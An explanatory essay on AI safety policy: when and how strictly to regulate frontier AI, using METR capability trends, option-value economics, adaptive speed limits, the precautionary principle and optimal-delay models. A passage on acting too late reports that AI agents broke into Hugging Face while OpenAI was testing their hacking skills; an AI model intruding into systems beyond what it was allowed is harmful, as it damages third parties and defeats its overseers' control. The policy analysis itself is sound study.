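# Timing and strictness in AI safety policy

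## What counts as too early, too late, too weak or too strict?

AI safety policy covers the laws, company commitments and technical safeguards meant to keep AI from causing serious harm. Most of it concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. In early December 2026, thezvi's *AI #197* called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. Training and running such models takes a great deal of compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity that powers them.

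Two words for slowing down recur in this debate. A pause is a halt for a time to some stated activity, such as training or releasing frontier models. Pacing is milder: developers deliberately limit how fast frontier capabilities improve, without necessarily stopping. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a voluntary slowdown of this kind in September 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (Older writing on technology law, such as a post by Technology Liberation Front (2018), has a "pacing problem" that is something else, the tendency of law to lag behind technology.)

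Much of the worry about speed comes from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. By that definition, it is a matter of degree and has already begun. The Indian Express reserves the term for a system that designs and builds its own successor with no human involved, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports having built.

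People arguing about safety measures tend to conflate when a measure starts, how much it demands, and how fast development proceeds under it. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a commitment that shows the difference. By the time its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. That threshold sets the timing, while the security and monitoring requirements determine how strict the commitment is. Neither limits speed, so Anthropic could meet the commitment in full and go on improving its models as fast as it can. A pause, by contrast, stops development and may require nothing else.

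Whether a rule is early or late also depends on when the danger is expected, so the same rule can be early on one forecast and late on another. These forecasts change. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that people who fear a rogue superintelligence used to place it perhaps a decade away and now speak of the next few years, though many of their premises remain contested.

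### The four errors

The first draft of the European Union's AI Act, from 2021, came too early to address what policymakers worried about later, because nobody could yet specify it. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, found no use of "large language model", "transformer" or "generative" in the draft's more than 100 pages. Policymakers at the time worried mainly about discrimination and surveillance. The draft's failure to cover a later worry differs from the way people usually picture a premature rule, which is as a restriction on something harmless.

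OpenAI's expansion of its safety work in 2026 is an example of acting too late. In July, agents (AI models that act over many steps on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, described the break-in in an investigation that August. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and the company says that growth picked up significantly after its response to the incident. Although some of this work was under way before July, and more of it might not have prevented the break-in, the faster growth came after the harm.

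Outside review of AI companies is arguably too weak. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI itself. The review came at a useful time, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it called proprietary, so outsiders can't check the central finding. Mother Jones points out that such access depends on company policy, and contrasts the arrangement with the stricter independence of bank examiners.

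An overly strict AI rule is harder to illustrate without a hypothetical. Bryan and Teodoridis imagine a legislature that caps the size of models to prevent risky ones. They cite growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to interpret and easier to align (to make them do what their users intend). If so, the cap would block the models that could solve the problem. The example shows how a strict rule could backfire, but it doesn't establish that size caps do, because the evidence dates from 2024 and a larger model that is easier to align can still do more damage when something goes wrong.

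### Who decides, and at which stage

A company can set these terms for itself, as Anthropic did with its line, and can change them just as freely. A legislature can bind every developer in its territory, but it moves slowly. If several countries agree to act together, they can bind rivals who would otherwise cite each other as a reason to carry on. The European Union falls between these two cases, with one law for many countries. In the United States, Mother Jones describes audit requirements taking shape at the same time in state laws, in agreements with the White House and in Congress.

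Whoever decides must also choose a point in a model's life:

- Before training, a rule can forbid a line of research or cap the size of a model or the compute that goes into it.
- During internal use, it can require security, monitoring or limits on what the developer does with a model that the public has not seen.
- At release, it can require tests first, or restrict who gets access.
- After release, it can force a model off the market or make the developer pay for harm.

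Much product law applies at the last two points. For AI, the second point has become important because the models that matter most may not be for sale. The METR researchers attributed Anthropic's acceleration to unreleased models, and The Indian Express lists three whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. A law that applied only at release would not have covered any of them while they were helping to build their successors. As a result, according to 80,000 Hours, each new model arrives sooner, which leaves less time to verify that it is safe before it starts work on the next.

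### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

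The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's harms stay hidden at first because the technology is still changing, and its effects only show once people have built it into products, deployed it and scaled it up. Control gets harder later because other things come to depend on the technology. Changing it then means changing them as well, and the people who rely on them will object.

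*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, describes the same choice for governments facing AI. They can act early and risk stifling innovation or locking in badly designed rules, or act late and find that the chance for meaningful governance has gone.

The severity of the dilemma depends on assumptions about time, knowledge and who holds power. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) separates these assumptions and questions them. With AI, testing before release can reveal some harms ahead of wide use, which reduces the early lack of knowledge. But early control is only easy if someone can exercise it, and competing companies may find restraint difficult from the start. The remedies Collingridge proposed, as listed by Genus and Stirling, include making decisions that are easy to correct and keeping several technical options open, which is close to what economists call option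 value.

### What speed does to the dilemma

Collingridge's argument holds at any speed of progress, but the speed determines how much time there is between "too early to know" and "too late to change". The most common measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model runs.

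If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, then over $T$ months it grows by a factor of $2^{T/d}$. If a law needs 24 months to go from proposal to taking effect, the horizon grows in that time by a factor of 64 at four months per doubling, or about 11 at seven months. If legislators propose the law when models can manage two-hour tasks, it would take effect when models can manage tasks of 128 hours (over three working weeks) in the first case and about 22 hours in the second.

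METR originally estimated that AI time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. The estimates METR (2026) published in January depend heavily on the starting year, and *WeirdML Time Horizons* offers a separate check on a different benchmark. The last column below applies the formula to each doubling time.

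| Estimate | Doubling time (95% interval where given) | Growth over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2019 | 196.5 days | about 13-fold |
| METR, models since 2023 | 130.8 days (107–161) | about 48-fold (23 to 113) |
| METR, models since 2024 | 88.6 days | about 300-fold |
| *WeirdML Time Horizons*, since June 2023 | 4.8 months (3.8–5.8) | 32-fold (18 to 80) |

Four months is a reasonable middle value for recent years, but 64 could easily be 20 or 100. In March 2026, METR corrected an error that affected its measurements, so the January rows are slightly out of date.

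METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data using different treatments of human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Lee (2026) noted in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In a copy of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that predates its November update, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it had at the time.

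A 64-fold increase in time horizon also doesn't necessarily mean a 64-fold increase in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for an AI, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's table lists time horizons of under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so models crossed the easier range during the same period that produced the fast doubling times. Some of that speed may not carry over to longer tasks.

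Automatically scored software tasks cover only a narrow range of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that the exponential trend continued for some capabilities, but that results were weaker on tasks that call for judgment. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data on real research work to estimate that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while extrapolation from benchmarks predicts lengths 33 and 41 times greater, respectively.

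A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each, so a lower starting level alone gives a slow legislature less extra time than it takes to pass the law. Slower growth would give it far more, and Naam argues for that too. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. At lower reliability, OpenAI's figures look different. In March its agents succeeded on 23% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, and by October they succeeded on 35% of tasks twice that long. That implies more than one doubling in seven months, if the tasks are comparable. Which rate matters depends on the danger. An attacker who can retry many times may need only occasional success, whereas handing over a research programme requires reliability.

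This arithmetic assumes a fixed doubling time, which recursive self-improvement would change. If doublings took four months in the first year of drafting and two months in the second, there would be nine doublings in 24 months, a 512-fold increase. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on a broad capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), though this covers only one company and one index. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

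### Why a late measure usually has to be stricter

Timing and strictness partly substitute for each other. Suppose that the danger is six doublings away, which is 24 months at four months each, and that the safety work that must come first takes 36 months and has just begun. A slowdown that starts today has to hold development to two thirds of full speed. If it starts after 12 months, the limit is one half, and after 18 months it is one third. If it starts after 24 months, development has to stop completely for a year. (After $s$ months of waiting, the permitted speed is $(24-s)/(36-s)$ of the full rate.) The total delay is 12 months in every case, but a later start makes the restriction shorter and stricter.

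The result depends on the doubling time. If each doubling takes seven months, the same six doublings take 42 months, the safety work finishes first, and no slowdown is necessary. This is one reason people who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to slow down.

There are also limits to how far acting early and acting strictly can substitute for each other. Once development has passed the danger point, extra strictness cannot make up for the missing protection, especially against a model whose files anyone can already download. A mild early measure can replace a harsh late one only if it is aimed at the right thing, and the European draft of 2021 suggests that it may easily be aimed at the wrong one. Waiting could also reveal that the danger was smaller than people feared.

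Winter and Bullock argue that if governments start building capacity only once the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for "proportionate action". They haven't measured this, but their reasoning fits the arithmetic above. They want governments to establish reporting duties, whistleblower protections and the ability to test models early, at what they expect to be negligible cost to companies, and to hold back binding limits until the need is clear. That plan depends on how quickly a government can turn its preparations into a rule. At four months per doubling, the horizon grows almost threefold during a six-month gap between the decision and the rule.

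## When is it better to wait for evidence?

Delaying binding limits until the need is clear makes sense only if policymakers can learn something by waiting and the choice is still open afterwards. Economists worked out this logic in the 1970s for decisions about building on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can lower the net benefits of building. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, summarize the two papers as showing that someone facing an irreversible choice with uncertain benefits should delay if there is a chance to learn more, even though waiting has disadvantages. The benefit of keeping the choice open until more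 is known is called option value.

### Where option value comes from

Suppose a developer can launch a technology now or hold it back for one period. A launch is permanent, whereas holding back leaves the launch available later. Let $X$ be what the launch will turn out to be worth, which nobody knows yet. A developer who must decide on present knowledge can get the larger of $E[X]$, the average over the possible outcomes, and zero, the value of never launching. A developer who finds out $X$ first will launch if it is positive and drop the project if it is negative, which is worth $E[\max(X,0)]$ on average. Finding out first can never be worse:

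$$E[\max(X,0)] \ge \max(E[X],0)$$

The two sides are equal only when no discovery could change the decision.

*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) splits the benefit of waiting into two parts. Simple option value is the value of being able to launch later even if nothing new is learned. The value of learning, which environmental economists call quasi-option value, is how much more that option is worth if new evidence will arrive before the decision, discounted for the delay. Launching now is right only if its expected value exceeds the sum of the two.

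Cost-benefit analysis often skips this step by replacing uncertain outcomes with their averages. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, show that this biases decisions towards immediate development. They also warn against concluding that immediate development is always wrong. In the original paper, which they quote, Arrow and Fisher write that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which a planner then weighs against the costs as usual.

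### A two-period example

If a technology will yield 100 with probability 0.8 and cause an irreversible loss of 400 with probability 0.2, launching it now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0. The developer could instead wait one period, learn which outcome would occur, and launch only if it is the good one. With a discount factor of 0.9 (a gain one period later counts for 0.9 of the same gain today), waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72. The loss drops out because the developer never launches the harmful version. All 72 is quasi-option value, since delaying the launch without learning anything would still be worth 0.

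Waiting rarely reveals the whole truth, and many people would put the risk of a particular launch well below 20%, so the table below varies both assumptions. The last column shows the smallest share of harmful technologies that evidence gathered during the wait must expose to make waiting worthwhile. It assumes that this evidence never makes a harmless technology look harmful.

| Probability of the loss | Value of launching now | Value of waiting, if the truth comes out | Share of harmful cases the wait must expose |
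|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 72 | any |
| 10% | 50 | 81 | 14% |
| 5% | 75 | 85.5 | 42% |
| 3% | 85 | 87.3 | 79% |
| 1% | 95 | 89.1 | waiting loses even at 100% |

If waiting brings certainty, launching immediately is better only when the risk is below about 2.4%, whereas a launch would be justified at any risk under 20% by a simple comparison of averages. The lower the risk, the better the evidence has to be to justify waiting. At a 3% risk, a round of testing that misses a quarter of dangerous systems isn't worth the delay.

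These thresholds are very sensitive to the size of the loss. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 400, the 2.4% threshold would fall to 0.1%. So two people can accept the same model and the same probability of disaster but disagree about waiting, because one is thinking of extinction and the other of a bad year of cybercrime. The few attempts to measure option value in environmental policy also suggest that the stakes matter more than option value does. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost-benefit analysis, cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to other countries.

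### If waiting teaches nothing

The example assumes that the developer learns the truth just by waiting. If waiting revealed nothing, the developer would face the same gamble one period later, and waiting would be worth 0.9 × 0 = 0.

A small launch can then beat both waiting and launching in full. Suppose that a release at 5% of full scale reveals the truth, and that gains and losses shrink in proportion. The small release is worth 0 on average (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20). If it goes well, the developer can add the remaining 95% one period later, and this option is worth 68.4 on average (0.9 × 0.8 × 95). That is much better than nothing, but slightly less than the 72 from waiting when waiting alone reveals the truth.

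The plan depends on the small release having a small worst case. If a release at 5% of the scale brings 5% of the benefits but risks the full loss of 400, the plan is worth 4 − 80 + 68.4 = −7.6, and the developer should never launch. With AI, a small release can limit the worst case or leave it unchanged. A company can end a trial of a customer-service model with a few hundred users with little harm done, but it can't recall a model whose files are public. Even testing can go wrong, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

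Fisher and Hanemann distinguish dependent learning, in which only development produces the information, from independent learning, in which the information comes from elsewhere. An oil company has to drill some wells to find out whether a field is worth exploiting, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of rare plants without anyone clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was often the more relevant case for environmental harm, because research usually resolves that kind of uncertainty. They also pointed out that information seldom arrives just because time passes. Somebody has to pay for the research, so a pause without any research is close to the case where waiting produces no information.

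AI seems to involve both kinds of learning. Researchers could study existing models for years without anyone training a larger one, and much of what they learned about testing and monitoring would probably apply to larger models too. But they can't examine a capability that no model has yet. How much they would learn during a pause therefore depends on how closely the next generation of models resembles the current one, and the faster capabilities improve, the less safely they can assume a close resemblance.

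The original proofs also do not cover decisions that allow small launches, because they dealt with all-or-nothing choices and benefits proportional to scale. Later economists reported exceptions when the decision maker can choose any scale and the benefits are not proportional to it. Narain and colleagues reviewed these exceptions and argued that most were mistaken, and that the genuine ones were "somewhat special" and probably unimportant in practice.

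### Laws lock in as well

Passing a law now also gives up the option of waiting until regulators know more. In *The Value of Waiting*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues that the benefits of a new rule must outweigh the loss of this flexibility. He adds that waiting doesn't leave AI unregulated, since there are already more than 500 relevant federal regulations, standards and other documents, as well as powers over consumer protection and product recalls. Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser, has made a related case against early AI law.

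People who want early law can use the same argument, because the technology may be just as hard to reverse. The OECD chapter describes two irreversibilities in climate policy. Nobody can recover the money spent on cutting emissions or undo the warming that happens while governments wait for better science. Either side can make its case look stronger by counting only the irreversibility that favours it.

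A second example can include both. Suppose a technology already in use has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and if it is, it will cause a loss of 400 unless a law prevents it. The law costs 5 in its first year and 45 over all later years (ignoring discounting). Passing it permanently now is worth 0.2 × 400 − 50 = 30. If the legislature instead spends a year finding out whether the danger is real, and passes the law only if it is, the result is worth 0.2 × (400 − 45) = 71, provided the harm doesn't arrive first. So waiting is better unless a real danger would have more than about a 58% chance of causing the loss within the year.

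Now suppose the legislature can repeal the law after a year if the danger turns out not to exist. Passing it now is then worth 0.2 × 350 − 0.8 × 5 = 66. Acting first is better than waiting if the chance of harm within the year exceeds about 7%.

Much of the disagreement about early AI law is over how easily a legislature can undo a bad law and how likely the harm is to come before the evidence. Rinehart's worry about rushed, poorly designed state laws concerns the first question. On the second, he writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". That is true only if there is time to respond after detection, and he doesn't show that there would be. Winter and Bullock are in effect trying to make waiting safer by using reporting duties and early testing to shorten the response time.

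Option value also counts against permanent bans. In the OECD's example, a planner can clear a forest for farming, preserve it forever, or wait. If farming might turn out to be worth more, waiting is better than committing to permanent preservation, because the planner can still preserve the forest later. By the same reasoning, a pause with a review is better than a permanent ban on some kind of AI, provided the reviewers will judge the evidence fairly. Someone who expects a future government to give in to commercial pressure might reasonably prefer the ban.

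### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Several economists have modelled how quickly society should adopt a technology such as AI. Their advice differs largely because they assume different ways of learning.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that society learns about the risks over time. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) describes this learning as public and independent of what firms or regulators decide. Since this learning doesn't require using the technology, it is best to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that, contrary to the common intuition that a more promising technology should be rolled out faster, quicker technological progress can make slower adoption optimal if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity.

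Gans, in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), assumes that regulators learn from real use. Delaying adoption also delays the evidence, so faster adoption is generally better in the model because it reveals harms so that they can be dealt with. The case is stronger if society can reverse the adoption. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles also assume learning from use in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They ask which rules would lead developers to make the best choice for society, and find that neither requiring regulatory approval nor requiring tests is enough. When tests are cheap, combining them with liability for harm comes close to producing that choice.

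In the two-period example, the wait worth 72 resembles what Acemoglu and Lensman describe, and the small launch worth 68.4 resembles what Gans describes. The two results are compatible. Gans's advice is weakest where a small amount of use could cause a large, irreversible loss, which is the case that worries most supporters of a slowdown. Acemoglu and Lensman's advice is weakest where there is little to learn from the systems already in use.

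### Adaptive speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. At each date, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, and it can't scale back down. It learns both from scaling up and from the passage of time. The two can be connected, for instance when a side effect of wide use only becomes visible years later. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is more willing to take the risk because it bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain.

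In the two-period example, waiting is worth 72 to both the firm and society. But if the firm bears only a fraction $a$ of the harm, launching now is worth $80 - 80a$ to it. If $a$ is below a tenth, the firm will launch at once, even though society would do much better to wait.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator sets a ceiling on how far the technology may have scaled by each date, and adjusts the ceiling as it learns more. The firm pays no tax below the ceiling and may not go above it. To set the ceiling, the regulator works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. In the version of the example where only use reveals the truth, the ceiling would be 5% in the first period, then rise to 100% if the news was good or stay at 5% if it was bad.

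They prove two theorems about this policy:

1. An adaptive speed limit gives society the best guarantee. Whatever the firm learns, and however keen it is within the model's assumptions, no other scheme of taxes, subsidies or limits has a better worst case.
2. If there are finitely many levels of the technology, it is the only policy with this guarantee (against both what the firm learns and what it wants) that is also time-consistent. At no later date could the regulator switch to a policy that does at least as well in every possible case and better in some. It therefore doesn't need to bind itself in advance to keep the policy in place.

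The intuition for the guarantee is fairly simple, though the proofs are long. If the firm scales up to the ceiling, society gets what it would have got by controlling the technology directly. If the firm stays below the ceiling, it has seen something discouraging or thinks it might soon. Because the firm is keener to scale than society is, news bad enough to hold it back would hold society back too, so the firm's private knowledge can only improve on the guaranteed outcome.

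A tax on every further step works less well, and Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) explain why for the case where only the firm learns. Without a hard limit, the firm may stay just optimistic enough to continue long after society would have wanted to stop. This risk arises naturally when harms are rare and extreme, because each period without a disaster makes the technology look a little safer. Under a constant tax rate, there is no bound on how badly society can do in the worst case.

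The theorems cover the worst case, so a regulator that knew more about what the firm would learn might do better with another policy. They also establish what form the limit should take, but not how strict it should be. To calculate the limit, a regulator needs its own estimates of the probability of harm and of what is at stake, and people disagree about both.

The model also has only one firm and one regulator, so it leaves out competing developers and countries beyond the regulator's reach. It assumes that the regulator can see how far the technology has scaled, which is hard when developers use their most capable systems internally for months before anyone outside has access. It also leaves "scale" undefined for AI, though limits on training compute, the number of users and the speed of research would be very different policies. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that where to set the limits,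 who should decide and how to enforce them are open questions.

One version of the model adds another benefit of going slowly, which is that it gives people time to make the technology safer. A harmful technology can become safe over time, but this happens less readily at larger scale. Adaptive speed limits are still the best robust policy in this version, though the ceiling has to be recalculated.

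Koh and Sanguanmoo don't claim that such limits are needed yet. With hindsight, they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems haven't caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from scaling. This is a fair point about 2023, but it relies partly on the absence of disasters so far, and their earlier paper gives reason to distrust that evidence when harms are rare and extreme. They also dated that version June 2026, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face.

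### The precautionary principle

All of these calculations need probabilities, or at least a starting estimate. The precautionary principle is a rule for cases where scientists can't agree on an estimate, and its versions require very different things.

Under weak versions of the precautionary principle, uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. The best-known is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, under which governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not put off "cost-effective measures" just because the science is uncertain. A government can accept this and still decide that a particular measure costs too much. Strong versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature holds that where people don't fully understand the possible harm, "the activities should not proceed". In the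 two-period example, a weak version would let a regulator require the wait even if no one had yet established the 20% figure. A strong version would forbid the launch even if the figure were 1%, where the losses from waiting exceed the benefits.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) reviews the case law on the precautionary principle, which is well established in the European Union but disputed in international law. EU courts have extended it from the environment to health and consumer safety, and have held that authorities must act once they have serious scientific information about the possible risks of a new product. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found no authoritative decision by an international court that recognized the principle as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law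 of the Sea saw a trend towards giving it that status. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, that a precautionary approach doesn't necessarily reverse the burden of proof.

Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle nevertheless applies to AI, and that together with the human right to life it obliges states to regulate the risk of extinction. Most of the cases they cite concern pollution, chemicals and food, so extending the principle this far would be a large step. They concede that reversing the burden of proof doesn't yet have enough international support. Even on their reading, then, the law would require governments to act on the risk but wouldn't require developers to prove that AI is safe.

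The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the best-known objection to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that precaution creates risks of its own, so a strong version of the principle ends up "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". For example, a regulator that holds back a new drug to rule out side effects also withholds it from patients it would have saved. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice some risks much more readily than others, and apply the principle only to the ones they notice. In AI, a slowdown could delay medical advances or let a less careful developer take the lead, so a rule that required proof of harmlessness would block the slowdown too.

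Sunstein's objection is convincing against strong versions of the precautionary principle, but it gives little reason to reject the weak ones, which he accepts. It also doesn't show that the risks of acting and waiting are equal. Sunstein supports special precautions against catastrophes whose probability is unknown, so long as regulators also consider the precautions' downsides. For AI, that again means comparing an irreversible loss with the benefits lost through delay, even if the numbers are rough.

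### How much evidence should AI policy require?

The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by about 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described the problem in January 2025 as an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities can advance suddenly, before there is much research on the risks they bring. Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may leave society unprepared or find it impossible to reduce the risk. This is a version of Collingridge's dilemma that emphasizes how much proof a government should ask for.

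Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, and his co-authors want policy to rest on scientific understanding of the risks and of which remedies work. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), they call for more research into how much risk AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines, more transparency from developers, and better monitoring for early signs of harm. They also want policymakers to decide in advance which findings should lead to which responses, which is close to setting triggers. In a 2025 follow-up in *Science*, they added that policy should help produce evidence faster as well as respond to it.

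Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell value evidence, but argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that requiring too much of it before regulating favours delay and leads governments to neglect certain risks. One reason is that the available evidence is skewed. Harms that are measurable and have happened before are easier to study than diffuse or new ones. AI companies also control much of the information about their own systems and can choose what to publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's review.

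They also cite the tobacco companies of the 1960s and the fossil fuel companies of the 1980s, which called for more research to put off regulation. These examples show that such calls can be a tactic, but not whether they are one now. Evidence that smoking kills was already strong by the mid-1960s, whereas the evidence on catastrophic risk from AI is thin and experts disagree about it. People are also more likely to remember the industries that were wrong to ask for more proof than the ones that were right.

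The practical proposals are more similar than the titles suggest. Casper and his co-authors list 15 regulatory goals that would help governments find and study risks, such as registering models, reporting incidents, allowing independent assessments and protecting whistleblowers. Bommasani's group supports several similar measures. Casper's group argues that such rules need less evidence to justify them than rules that restrict what developers may build, because they cost less and produce the evidence that later decisions need. They therefore increase the option value of waiting, since policymakers learn more while they wait.

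The groups differ more on how to handle binding limits while the evidence is still coming in. A single standard of proof would work badly for that decision. In the two-period example, a government that intervened only when harm was more likely than not would let a technology launch at a 49% risk, with an expected loss of 145. A government that required the wait whenever it had any doubt would do so even at a 1% risk, and lose about 6 each time.

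## How long a delay would be worth its cost?

The two-period example allowed a single wait of fixed length. In practice, a developer or government could postpone a dangerous launch year after year and would need to know when to stop. A simple rule is to keep waiting as long as the reduction in the chance of catastrophe from another year outweighs the losses from that year of delay.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this rule to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He measures the harm of a year's delay mainly in deaths that such AI might have prevented. He also describes an earlier, simpler version by Binder (2021), in which the drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies a similar rule to a single AI lab, under which a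 month's delay is worthwhile if the lab's research reduces later danger by more than the extra month of exposure adds.

### A worked example

Suppose that launching a superintelligent system today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Suppose also that a successful launch would end most disease and ageing, and that 0.7% of living people die each year before they can benefit. These assumptions are illustrative and don't come from Bostrom or Binder, but the death rate is close to the real one, since Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year out of just over 8 billion people.

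Waiting for one year cuts the risk from 20% to 18%, which raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 82%. It also means that only 99.3% of today's people are still there to enjoy it. Since 82% of 99.3% is 81.4%, the year is worth its cost. In general, if research removes a fraction $g$ of the risk $p$ each year and a fraction $m$ of people die, another year pays when

$$(1-m)\,(1-(1-g)p) > 1-p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{m}{m+g-mg}$$

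With these numbers, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the risk is above about 6.6%. After ten years the risk is 7.0%, so an eleventh year still helps slightly. After eleven years it is 6.3%, so the launch should go ahead.

The result depends heavily on how fast safety research progresses. The table varies only that speed and keeps the starting risk at 20% and the death rate at 0.7%.

| Risk removed each year | Waiting pays while risk is above | Best wait | Risk at launch |
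|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41% | none | 20% |
| 3% | 19% | 2 years | 18.8% |
| 5% | 12.4% | 10 years | 12.0% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 11 years | 6.3% |
| 20% | 3.4% | 8 years | 3.4% |
| 50% | 1.4% | 4 years | 1.3% |
| 90% | 0.8% | 2 years | 0.2% |

A long delay is best only if safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Someone who expects research to remove 1% of the risk each year should launch now, while someone who expects 10% should wait eleven years. Nobody knows the true rate, which depends on how many researchers work on safety during the delay and what systems they have access to.

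### Bostrom's model for people alive today

Bostrom takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, considering only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view would also count everyone who might live later, but he leaves that analysis for future work.

He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year and implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If $x$ is the risk that everyone dies, launching raises average life expectancy when $(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$, which is true if $x$ is below 97%.

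The 97% figure depends on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest tolerable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good. Bostrom has since said that he didn't mean to call a 97% risk acceptable, only to show that life expectancy would rise under these assumptions.

The second calculation adds the option of waiting while safety improves. The best launch time is

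$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}$$

Here $p_0$ is the risk of launching today and $r$ is the continuous rate at which that risk falls (0.105 if it falls by a tenth each year). The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are $m_0$ = 1/40 and $m_1$ = 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once.

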